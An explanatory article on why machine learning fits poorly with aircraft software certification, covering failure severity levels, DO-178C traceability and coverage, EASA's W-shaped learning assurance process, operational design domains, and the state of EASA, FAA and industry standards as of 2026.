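# Certifying Machine Learning in Aerospace and Related Industries: Virtual Certification, Robust Design and Risk Analysis

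## How aircraft are certified and why machine learning does not fit

Before an aircraft enters service, a public authority certifies that its design meets safety rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does this in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does it in the United States. Over decades, manufacturers have developed ways to show these agencies that a design complies. They run physical tests, simulate conditions that are costly or dangerous to test, design aircraft to tolerate variation in materials and weather, and systematically analyze what can fail.

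Machine learning produces software that derives its behaviour from example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In aviation, some models would run on board, for instance to find a runway in a camera image. Others run only on the ground, where engineers use them to design an aircraft or predict how it will behave. The onboard models conflict most directly with current certification practice because it assumes that a person decided what each piece of software should do.

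### How a design gets its approval

The authority approves a design by issuing a type certificate. To obtain one, the manufacturer (the "applicant") shows that the design complies with a set of rules, which for large aeroplanes is CS-25 in Europe and Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations in the United States. Many of these rules specify a result but not how to achieve it, so the applicant also needs a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that the design meets the rule. For cockpit design, for example, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, in the CS-25 equipment rules, accepts statements of similarity to an approved aircraft, design descriptions, calculations, evaluations and tests. The applicant and the agency must agree on which to use.

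Both authorities publish documents describing ways to show compliance that they will accept. EASA calls such a document an AMC (acceptable means of compliance), and the FAA calls it an advisory circular. These documents refer to technical standards from the industry bodies SAE International, RTCA and EUROCAE, which is RTCA's European counterpart. None of this guidance is compulsory, and a company may propose its own method. However, *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) points out that the company then has no certainty that the authority will accept the result.

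Rules also lag behind technology. When a design has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the authority writes a special condition, an extra binding requirement for that design which aims at the same level of safety. The FAA did this for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. It is not obvious whether a learned component (a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model) needs one. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) expect no change to the regulations for models that finish their training before installation. The rules require a system to safely perform its intended function in all foreseeable conditions. This requirement makes sense for a neural network as much as for a hydraulic pump, but the survey finds no accepted way to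 show that a neural network meets it.

### From a failure to a level of rigour

The most important rule for onboard systems is numbered 25.1309 in both Europe and the United States. The European guidance for it is AMC 25.1309, and the American guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Together with the industry standards, these documents prescribe how much engineering work an aircraft function requires.

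The applicant begins by listing what the aircraft and its systems must do, such as warning the crew that the aircraft is flying too fast. For each function, engineers identify failure conditions by asking what would happen if the function were lost or gave a wrong result. This functional hazard assessment follows methods in the SAE document ARP4761A. The engineers then grade the severity of each failure condition by its worst effect on the aircraft, its occupants and its crew. The severity determines how often the condition may occur. It also determines the design assurance level (DAL), a letter from A to E that sets how rigorously a company must develop the function and the items that carry it out. ARP4754B governs how these levels are assigned and how the system as a whole is developed. LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing v2.1* lists the standard severity for each letter.

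| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to work reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
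| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Engineers calculate this probability as an average over the whole fleet, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type by those aircraft's total flight hours. At a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the expected number of occurrences in a fleet that flies 100 million hours is 0.1.

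The British authority arrived at this figure by a rough calculation around the Concorde programme, and EASA repeats the reasoning. Historically, a serious accident from operational or airframe causes happened about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. New designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Nobody can check that total until every system has been analysed, so the authority assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

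The FAA warns that a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and any group of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure. A second computer therefore offers much less protection against a design mistake that both computers share than against wear.

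### Why software has no failure rate

Probability targets work for parts such as valves because engineers have records of how often they stick. If two independent valves each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights. Software has no comparable failure rate, because it does not wear out. A program gives a wrong output because someone made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and it will give that output again whenever the same circumstances recur. The FAA defines a failure as an event in which a part stops functioning as intended, and an error as a mistake that may cause such an event.

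Engineers used to find errors in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems because they have too many states, so it allows development assurance instead. This is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. Rapita Systems, which supplies verification tools for avionics, says the underlying reason is that the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

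Airbus objected to this substitution when EASA revised its guidance, arguing that the draft wrongly treated a DAL as a safety objective. EASA accepted the comment only in part. It replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. A level A program therefore comes with evidence that it was developed through a process the industry trusts for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, but not with a claim that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

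DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C, defines this process for software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that would meet them, and descriptions of the evidence to keep. It has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

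### One requirement, followed down to the code

CS-25 requires every large aeroplane to have a device that sounds a distinctive warning whenever the speed exceeds the maximum operating speed, VMO, by more than 6 knots, or the corresponding Mach number limit by more than 0.01. Manufacturing tolerances must not delay the warning beyond these thresholds.

Suppose an aircraft has a VMO of 340 knots and its overspeed warning must sound by 346. If the sensors and electronics can be wrong by 2 knots, the engineers set the threshold at 344, and a high-level software requirement records that number and its Mach equivalent. Low-level requirements then specify which input carries the airspeed, how often the program reads it, and what happens if the sensor marks its own data as invalid. A programmer turns them into a line of code that reads, in effect, "if the data are valid, and either the speed or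 the Mach number is above its limit, sound the warning". Testers use the requirements to write cases for values just below and just above the threshold, and for invalid data.

DO-178C requires these pieces to be linked in both directions. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), each requirement must lead to the code that implements it, the tests that check the code and the results of those tests. Each line of code must also trace back to a requirement. Code that doesn't is either unwanted or evidence of a missing requirement.

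Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The overspeed line has three conditions, which give eight combinations of true and false, but four well-chosen tests satisfy MC/DC. If the tests never exercise a branch, engineers must find out why it exists. The method works because a conventional program's behaviour is defined by its statements and branches.

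### The same exercise with an image classifier

Now suppose the function is to decide whether a camera image shows a runway. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues, from Stanford University and the autonomous flight developer Xwing, rate failure to detect a runway as major. That puts the function at level C, with a tolerated failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The process still works up to this point, because the function, failure condition, severity and DAL do not depend on how the software is built.

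The usual tool for such a task is a neural network, a large formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and a further adjustable number called a bias, and in a common design replaces a negative total by zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Even a toy network that takes a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, passes it through 64 units and ends in two outputs ("runway", "no runway") has 65,730 weights and biases. An algorithm, not a person, sets these values during training. It compares the network's answers with the correct labels on a set of example images, the training data, and adjusts the values step by step to reduce the error. Developers use a second set, the validation data, to compare versions and pick settings such as the number of units.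 They hold back a third set, the test data, to estimate how the finished network performs on images that were not used to develop it.

The difficulty in certifying machine learning starts one level below the high-level requirement. It is not unpredictability in the everyday sense, since Vidot and colleagues and Durand and colleagues both consider only networks that stop learning before installation, and Durand and colleagues also assume that such a network always gives the same answer to the same input.

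The requirement "detect a runway" is easy to write, but the low-level requirements are hard because they would have to describe how a runway looks through every sensor, in every weather and light. Vidot and colleagues conclude that neither text nor modelling techniques can define all those appearances, so developers collect images, perhaps millions, and rely on them to complete the specification. A reviewer can see that a written condition such as "above 344 knots" covers every possible speed, whereas an image of a runway in drizzle covers only that image. How the network handles sleet depends on what it learned from other images, and a reviewer cannot easily see what the collection lacks. The best available aid is the operational design domain (ODD), a stated range of conditions and inputs in which the component is meant to work. Engineers can check the data against the ODD, but they then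 have to show that the ODD itself is complete.

The next link, from requirement to code, is missing. A weight might be 0.083 because that value helped reduce the error over the whole training set. No requirement specifies that value, and no engineer can say what would be wrong with 0.085. A developer can classify the weights as parameter data items, the DO-178C category for configuration values kept outside the program code. That category works well for a table of pump limits, where someone can compare each entry with its source, but weights have no such source.

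Coverage is the measure least suited to machine learning. The code that runs the toy network is a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero, so a single photograph of anything will normally execute every statement. Retraining the network until it was wrong about every image would not change the coverage result, because the code would stay the same. Some researchers have tried measuring whether the tests switch on each unit instead. A handful of images may do that too, but the network's response depends on which units are active together, and 64 units allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Luettig and colleagues report that studies have found neurons to be a poor substitute for lines of code in measuring how much behaviour the tests cover.

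A machine learning model can also meet its requirements and still endanger the aircraft. Luettig and colleagues consider a requirement that a model recognise an object with 98% probability. If tests show that the model meets it, the remaining 2% of wrong answers violate no requirement, so the usual search for development errors has nothing to correct. Engineers can try to contain these wrong answers through requirements on the rest of the system, which fits current safety standards. Alternatively, they could enter a failure probability for the model into the safety analysis, as they would for a valve, but the field does not yet have a method for calculating that probability.

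Researchers disagree about how much of the lost traceability needs to be restored. Vidot and colleagues suggest that explanations of how a network reaches its outputs may have to compensate for it where the safety level is high. Durand and colleagues would treat the network as a black box, arguing that architectures change too fast and that performance is what matters, as with a piece of hardware. They would have the applicant keep every dataset under version control, show that the test data span the ODD, and compute a failure probability. This approach is workable, and it establishes which images a team used to build and test a given model, but it does not show a reviewer which images are missing. It also relies heavily on a measured failure rate, which DO-178C does not use. Durand and colleagues note that EASA regards such an estimate as necessary but insufficient.

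### What the gap analyses found

The industry formally acknowledged the problem in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), which EUROCAE published as ER-022. It reviews the existing software, hardware and system standards for safety-critical airborne and ground equipment, assesses whether they are compatible with the way developers build learned systems, and sets out what a new standard would have to supply. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee went on to draft that standard, ARP6983. In late 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that the draft concentrated at first on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in less critical uses. Meanwhile, EASA was developing guidance around a W-shaped process, which adds a cycle of data preparation and training before the usual cycle of implementation and testing.

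Luettig and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, carried out the most detailed public comparison among the works discussed here. They first screened the literature and kept 70 papers on aerospace uses of AI. Only three of the applications in them would rank as hazardous, and computer vision stood out as both complex and critical. They then went through the standards discipline by discipline, and the gaps extend well beyond DO-178C:

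- **Safety assessment.** The environment can drift away from the training data, so a component can begin to fail although nobody made a mistake and nothing wore out. The standards' division between errors and failures has no natural place for this.
- **System design.** Engineers protect critical functions with redundant computers that run deliberately different software. Nobody has settled what makes two trained models different enough: their data, their structure, their starting weights or all of these.
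- **Hardware.** Chips that accelerate neural networks tend to have many cores, features that make timing hard to predict, and makers who are reluctant to disclose the internal design that certification has to examine.
- **Tools.** DO-178C asks for the qualification of a software tool if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. Machine learning relies on many more tools than conventional programming, and some, such as dataset managers, match none of the existing criteria.
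- **Updates.** Retraining is routine in machine learning. In aviation, changing certified software triggers a new round of certification.

The same team built a small learned component and tried to certify it on paper. The system identifies the type of device plugged into an aircraft computer by measuring how the device's voltage varies with current. They first tested it on light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in four colours, with 20 LEDs per colour and 20 measurements of each. The system would be level D if it were used for cabin lighting, but level A if it were used for emergency lighting.

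The classifier scored perfectly on its training and validation data. The validation score is weaker evidence than it seems because the team drew both sets at random from the same measurements, so readings of one LED could appear in both. When tested on electric motors and empty sockets, the network assigned an LED colour every time, usually with complete confidence. On artificially aged LEDs, it was right in 83.3% of cases. The team had placed a second network in front of it to reject unfamiliar curves. This second network rejected the motors and empty sockets but missed a different model of green LED whose curve resembled that of a blue one. That error came from the training data, which contained only one kind of green LED, and not from faulty code. In a learned component, such an omission is a missing requirement.

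The experiment shows that the difficulty arises even with a small network. The classifier had a single hidden layer and ran on an ordinary avionics processor, but the team still could not demonstrate that its ODD was complete or say how much test data would be enough. Because this was a bench experiment with a very simple input, it cannot show how often a camera-based system would go wrong.

### Models that fly and models that stay on the ground

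In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, not even in passenger entertainment. By 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described AI as already supporting many airline operations, with safety-critical roles still to come. The article distinguishes software that helps with planning from software that could directly influence control of the aircraft, and predicts that the two will need different evidence.

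For certification, it is more useful to distinguish models that form part of an operating system from models that only help engineers create or justify a design. An onboard runway detector belongs to the first group and falls under 25.1309, with a failure condition, a severity and a DAL. A model in a ground station or an air traffic control system may in principle belong to this group too, under that system's own standards. A learned model that replaces a slow stress calculation in the design office belongs to the second group. It never flies and has no failure condition of its own. Its errors affect the aircraft through the decisions engineers base on it, such as making a part too thin or judging a test unnecessary.

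When a machine learning model replaces a slow engineering calculation, the authority must decide whether it can rely on the model's output, and aviation already has practices for this. The FAA expects applicants to identify and justify the assumptions, data and techniques in any safety analysis. If a critical assumption cannot be validated, the applicant must add conservatism or show that the conclusion does not depend on it. Engineers can also rerun a doubtful case with the slow calculation or test the part on a rig before anyone depends on the answer. There is no time for such checks when an aircraft on final approach relies on a network to detect whether the runway is clear.

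## Learning assurance: the process that regulators propose

EASA proposes a development process called learning assurance to replace the missing links between requirement, code and test. Its planned activities give confidence that a team has found and corrected errors in a model's data, training and implementation. When EASA introduced the idea, it reasoned that assurance has to shift to the data and to the way the model learns from them (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA sees the main challenge as guaranteeing generalisation, the ability of a model trained on a sample of data to perform adequately on operational data it has never seen.

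EASA develops the process in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Concept papers are not rules, and EASA warns that this one "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". However, EASA says in its AI roadmap that it already applies the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions. UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the British copy of one such condition, records that EASA introduced it because it had received a proposal to embed a deep neural network in a system.

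### Why the V became a W

Engineers usually draw development as a V. Down the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems and then for individual items. Programmers write the code at the bottom. Up the right side, testers check the items, then the systems, then the aircraft against the corresponding requirements. This process works only if the lowest-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them, and nobody can write such requirements for recognising a runway.

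EASA therefore puts two Vs side by side to form a W. The first starts with the learned component's requirements, descends through data and training, and rises to a trained model that engineers have verified on their development computers. The second starts with that model, descends to the software and hardware that will run it on the aircraft, and rises to tests on the finished equipment. The trained model, at the middle peak of the W, serves as a detailed design for the people who implement it, because it fixes every multiplication and addition that the onboard program must perform. Conventional software around the network still follows the usual single V.

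The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, divides the work in the same place. It treats the trained model as a mathematical function that needs new methods, and its implementation as "entirely traditional". For both the European and American regulators, then, the unsolved part is the first V. The W adds evidence about the data and about measured behaviour, but it does not restore the link from requirements to weights.

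### The phases, applied to a runway detector

| Phase | Input | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | System requirements, safety assessment, intended operations | Requirements for the learned component, its ODD, quality requirements for the data | Are the requirements correct and complete, and do they trace to the system's? |
| Data management | ODD and data quality requirements | Labelled training, validation and test sets | Do the data meet the quality requirements and span the ODD? |
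| Learning process management | Component requirements and a description of the data | Choice of model, training algorithm, performance measures and acceptable scores | Can these choices satisfy the requirements? |
| Training | Training and validation data, chosen settings | Trained model and training records | Does it score well enough on validation data, and does retraining give a similar result? |
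| Verification of the trained model | Trained model and test data | Measured performance, generalisation and robustness | Does the model meet its requirements on data kept out of training? |
| Implementation | Trained model and details of the onboard computer | A version that runs on that computer | Has any conversion changed the model's behaviour? |
| Verification of the implemented model | The converted model on the onboard computer | Test results, timing and memory use | Does it still meet the requirements, and does it match the trained model? |
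| Independent check of data and learning | Datasets, records and results from all earlier phases | Confirmation, or a list of faults to correct | Do people who did not do the work agree that it was sound? |

Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that shows pilots where the runway is. It first defines the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system will operate, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. The operational design domain (ODD) describes these conditions in more detail, at the level of the network's inputs. It adds ranges for the height of the sun, the size of the runway in the picture, brightness, blur and dirt on the lens. It includes factors such as blur, which a pilot would not mention when describing an approach, because the network has to handle them.

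*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) places the concept of operations, the OD and the ODD at the centre of learning assurance. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper, EASA calls the OD and ODD together a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace a given output to a requirement, but they can show that the output arose within the declared conditions.

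This substitute covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. If the company lists sun, distance and blur but forgets snow banks along the runway edge, its data can span the ODD and still contain no snow banks. Listing everything also takes work, since six parameters with five ranges each already make 15,625 combinations.

Next, the company collects images. EASA expects it to set requirements in advance for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling and protection from corruption, and for the independence of the three datasets. The data must also be complete, with examples from every part of the ODD, and representative, with those examples in the proportions that aircraft meet in service. These demands can conflict. If low sun in haze occurs on one approach in 500, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about 20 such pictures, too few to measure performance in those conditions.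 The company can add more, but it must then correct for their larger share when it estimates how often the system will fail in service.

The datasets also need to be independent of each other. Consecutive frames from one approach are almost identical, so the company should put all frames from an approach into the same dataset. Otherwise it repeats the flaw in the LED experiment, where readings of a single LED could appear in both the training and the validation data.

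Before training, the company records which type of model it will use, which error the training will minimise, and what scores it will accept. Fixing the scores in advance prevents a team from choosing whichever measure makes the finished model look best. EASA also wants evidence that the training is reproducible. Training usually starts from random weights, so engineers can repeat it from several starting points and compare the results. If only one run in ten produces a good detector, its score may be due to luck.

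Verification of the trained model contains the objective that applicants may find hardest. EASA asks them for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, and anticipates that statistical learning theory will supply the means of compliance. The quantity of interest is the generalisation gap:

gap = |E_out − E_in|

E_in is the model's average error on the data used to develop it, and E_out is its average error on everything it will meet in operation. Nobody can measure E_out directly. A bound is a mathematical guarantee that, with a stated confidence, the gap between the two is no larger than a stated number. For large networks, the classical bounds are often so loose that they permit an error rate above 100%. In practice, the argument therefore depends mostly on the test data, which must remain unseen during development. A team that repeatedly adjusts the model and retests it on the same images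 is gradually turning its test data into training data.

In this phase, EASA also expects applicants to verify that small changes to the input do not cause large changes in the output anywhere in the ODD, and that the model behaves acceptably in adverse conditions. Anticipated means of compliance range from tests with deliberately disturbed inputs to formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for a whole range of inputs.

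In the second V, engineers move the trained model to the onboard computer. This often has less memory than the development machine, so they may round the weights, for example from 0.083 to 0.08. Each change is tiny, but a network has thousands or millions of weights, and together the changes can switch its answer on a borderline image from "runway" to "no runway". EASA's objective is for the applicant to show that such conversions have not harmed the properties it verified earlier. EASA studied this half of the W with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based flight systems. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) makes it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the operational platform. Engineers can check this far more directly than they can check the training, because the trained model's output is the reference for every comparison.

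The independent check of data and learning comes last because nobody can confirm that the data are adequate until the final model has passed its tests on the real hardware. Reviewers can start earlier, however. Teams repeat the cycle of data, training and testing many times, and a labelling mistake is easier to correct in the first round.

### How EASA decides the amount of work

Two separate classifications determine how much assurance work is required. The DAL reflects the worst effect of a failure, and the AI level describes how the system shares work with a person. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four AI levels, and mefby describes how the agency subdivides them. The landing systems in the table are illustrative examples.

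| AI level | Relation to the human user | A landing system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded approach images for later study |
| 1 | Helps the user to perceive (1A) or to choose a decision or action (1B) | Outlines the runway (1A) or suggests a go-around (1B) |
| 2 | Acts by itself under human oversight, either towards the user's goal (2A) or towards a goal it shares with the user (2B) | Flies the approach that the pilot selected (2A) or divides the tasks of the approach with the pilot as conditions change (2B) |
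| 3 | Has full authority, with a person who can step in when alerted (3A) or with nobody involved (3B) | Lands while a remote operator stands by (3A) or lands alone (3B) |

A system with a low AI level can still be dangerous. A display that only outlines the runway is Level 1, but it could contribute to an accident if it outlined a taxiway instead in poor visibility and the pilot relied on it. The DAL reflects that danger. The AI level mainly determines how much the applicant must do about human factors, such as how the system explains its outputs and how the crew can override it.

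Every applicant starts with what EASA calls a trustworthiness analysis, which, according to mefby, is always done in full and covers the system's description, safety, information security and ethics. The depth of the remaining work depends on the DAL and the AI level. In Issue 02, EASA sorts the objectives by assurance level. At stricter levels, the applicant must meet more of them, some with independent verification. The paper also anticipates restrictions on learned components at DAL A and B until the agency has more experience. A developer could therefore follow every phase of the W for a DAL A function without any assurance of approval.

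Certification has traditionally been based on the consequences of a system's failure, with no credit for accidents it might prevent. Under EASA's newest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit could drop one assurance level, according to mefby, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. An EASA board would judge each case. The evidence is difficult to obtain before the system is in service, and one option in the paper is to gather data from real operations by running the system in "shadow operations".

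### Three checks without an agreed method

Much of the W-shaped process is ordinary engineering discipline, such as keeping records, controlling versions and reviewing work. Three checks go beyond this: whether the data are complete and representative, whether the model generalises, and whether it is robust. EASA managed a two-year research project on these checks, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis carried it out. EASA describes the project's aim as identifying concrete means of compliance for learning assurance.

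These checks are much more practical when the network's input is small. If a network receives five numbers, such as the distance, speeds and angles of another aircraft, engineers can divide the range of possible inputs into boxes and count the examples in each. They may also be able to prove properties for every point in a box. A camera image has thousands or millions of numbers, and no list of conditions describes it fully. Two images with the same sun height, distance and visibility can still differ in some unrecorded way that affects the network. Counting examples then shows only that the listed conditions appear in the data.

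EASA has published the project's final report, whose topics it calls central to making AI assurance practicable. But EASA's 2026 advice to other authorities sets no pass mark for any of the three checks. It suggests asking applicants how they selected the data and how they verified generalisation and robustness. So for now, each applicant has to propose a method and persuade the authority that it is good enough.

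### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA is turning the concept papers into regulation through rulemaking task RMT.0742. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task's terms of reference, divides the work into four parts: a general framework, generic acceptable means of compliance and guidance, adaptations for the aviation domains that the EU's AI Act names, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of rules EASA intends to amend has 17 entries, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

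On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each aviation domain. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says EASA planned it for 2026, but EASA had not published it by the time of AVweb's report. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* schedules this consolidation of the rules for 2024 to 2027.

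EASA's exploratory work has moved ahead of its rulemaking. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and error according to a reward) and symbolic AI (in which a program draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules). The rulemaking task still builds on Issue 02, so a company that wants to certify a Level 3 aircraft can consult Issue 03 but has no proposed rule to design against.

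EASA is writing new rules because of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, technical records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These apply to certified aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that those who write aviation rules for AI safety components must take the requirements into account. Avionics manufacturers will therefore encounter them as aviation rules. The Act is also why EASA, a safety agency, is writing about ethics and fairness, which the standards for airborne software never covered.

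EASA is treating ground tools separately, and its position on them is closer to existing practice. In its Asia-Pacific paper, EASA argues that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. Under this approach, a learned model that suggests a wing shape might need no qualification if engineers analyse the shape by other means, while a model whose stress predictions go straight into a compliance report would need it.

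### The missing industry standard

ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324, is to be the machine learning counterpart to DO-178C. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been working on it since 2019. EUROCAE held an open consultation on a draft in August and September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). As of that August, SAE and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

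They appear to have missed that date. EUROCAE (2026) still counts ED-324 as under development in its annual report of June 2026, and there is no sign that it has been published since. An earlier version of the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation, for functions up to DAL C. It leaves out information security and human factors. The runway detector would fall within this scope because the hazard analysis rated its failure as major. The scope would exclude a network that controlled an automatic landing, where a failure could be catastrophic, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning, although EASA discusses that technique in Proposed Issue 03. Even after the draft is published, an applicant would need other guidance on the most critical functions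 and on the crew's interaction with the system.

### How the FAA differs

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be sufficient for "learned AI", its term for models that do not change in service. An updated version of a learned model must go through safety assurance again. The FAA treats "learning AI", which continues to adapt in operation, as a separate, lower-priority category that may need new regulations.

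Some developers consider this freezing of the model decisive. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports an industry panel speaker's argument that offline training changes how engineers design systems, "but not the safety logic that governs them". That is true of hazard analysis, but developers still need evidence that a frozen network is correct, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

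The FAA states on *Technical Discipline*, a page about its chief scientific adviser on machine learning, that assurance of machine learning systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. The case for relying on it is strongest for low-criticality systems. Dmitriev and a co-author (2022) showed that a low-criticality learned system can meet all the objectives of current airborne standards, provided that its developers follow certain assumptions about their workflow. The FAA's plan is consistent with this finding. The agency wants companies to gain experience first with functions whose failure would be minor, or on small drones, where DAL D may be enough even for a system that could cause a loss of control.

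EASA writes a general framework first and then tests it on projects, while the FAA agrees criteria project by project, in documents called issue papers, and intends to generalise later. The agencies also disagree about how to describe AI. EASA has a category for "human-AI teaming", but the FAA insists on treating AI as an algorithm or computer. It says AI cannot be a copilot, because such language obscures who is responsible and can mislead pilots about how the system will fail. The FAA's roadmap excludes the ethical use of AI, except where an issue such as biased training data affects safety.

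Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, whereas the FAA does not predict how fast aviation will adopt AI. The FAA did estimate that harmonised assurance methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo for the end of 2024 and position papers on specific uses for early 2026, but gave no date for an advisory circular.

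The FAA does not appear to have since issued a final policy on certifying learned components, so an applicant in the United States still has to negotiate the evidence with the FAA for each project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report in the US Department of Transportation's archive, still recommends that the field develop AI-specific standards and certification processes. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

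### Does a good process show that the product is safe?

Completing all eight phases without a fault shows that the company worked carefully, but a careful team can still train a network that fails in drizzle. The same objection applies to DO-178C, but there traceability ties the process to the product, and the industry has decades of experience with aircraft whose software went through it. Learning assurance lacks both that traceability and that experience. At an FAA meeting in 2024, Natasha Neogi of NASA asked what evidence is sufficient to show that a learned component meets its requirements. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) warns that without an answer the industry cannot manage the risks or the benefits effectively.

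A defender of learning assurance can reply that it examines the trained model as well as the process used to build it. Engineers measure the model's performance, test its robustness and repeat the tests on the aircraft's hardware. The process makes those measurements believable. A score of 99.9% means little if test images leaked into the training data, and only controlled records can show that they did not. A defender can also argue that critics demand something no method can provide. As mefby explains EASA's position, nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system, so the aim is to bound the uncertainty and manage it.

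The reply is fairly convincing at moderate levels of risk. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach with 95% confidence, a company needs about 30,000 independent, representative approaches without a failure, which is expensive but conceivable. The number needed is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate, and for a catastrophic failure condition it runs into billions. At that level measurements can't provide enough evidence, so the argument would have to rest on the process alone, which lacks the service record that made DO-178C acceptable. The draft standard's limit of DAL C is consistent with this.

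Some researchers would therefore organise the evidence differently. The FAA and NASA are exploring the overarching properties, three general properties that an applicant would demonstrate by whatever means suit the technology:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what users and the aircraft actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
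- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the runway detector, intent covers the requirements and the ODD, and correctness covers most of the testing in the W. Innocuity is harder, because the weights that recognise runways may also respond to a straight motorway with white lines, and engineers cannot remove that response the way they could delete a stray piece of code. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI and has planned research to catalogue the unexpected behaviour of learned systems, so that designers can protect against it elsewhere in the aircraft.

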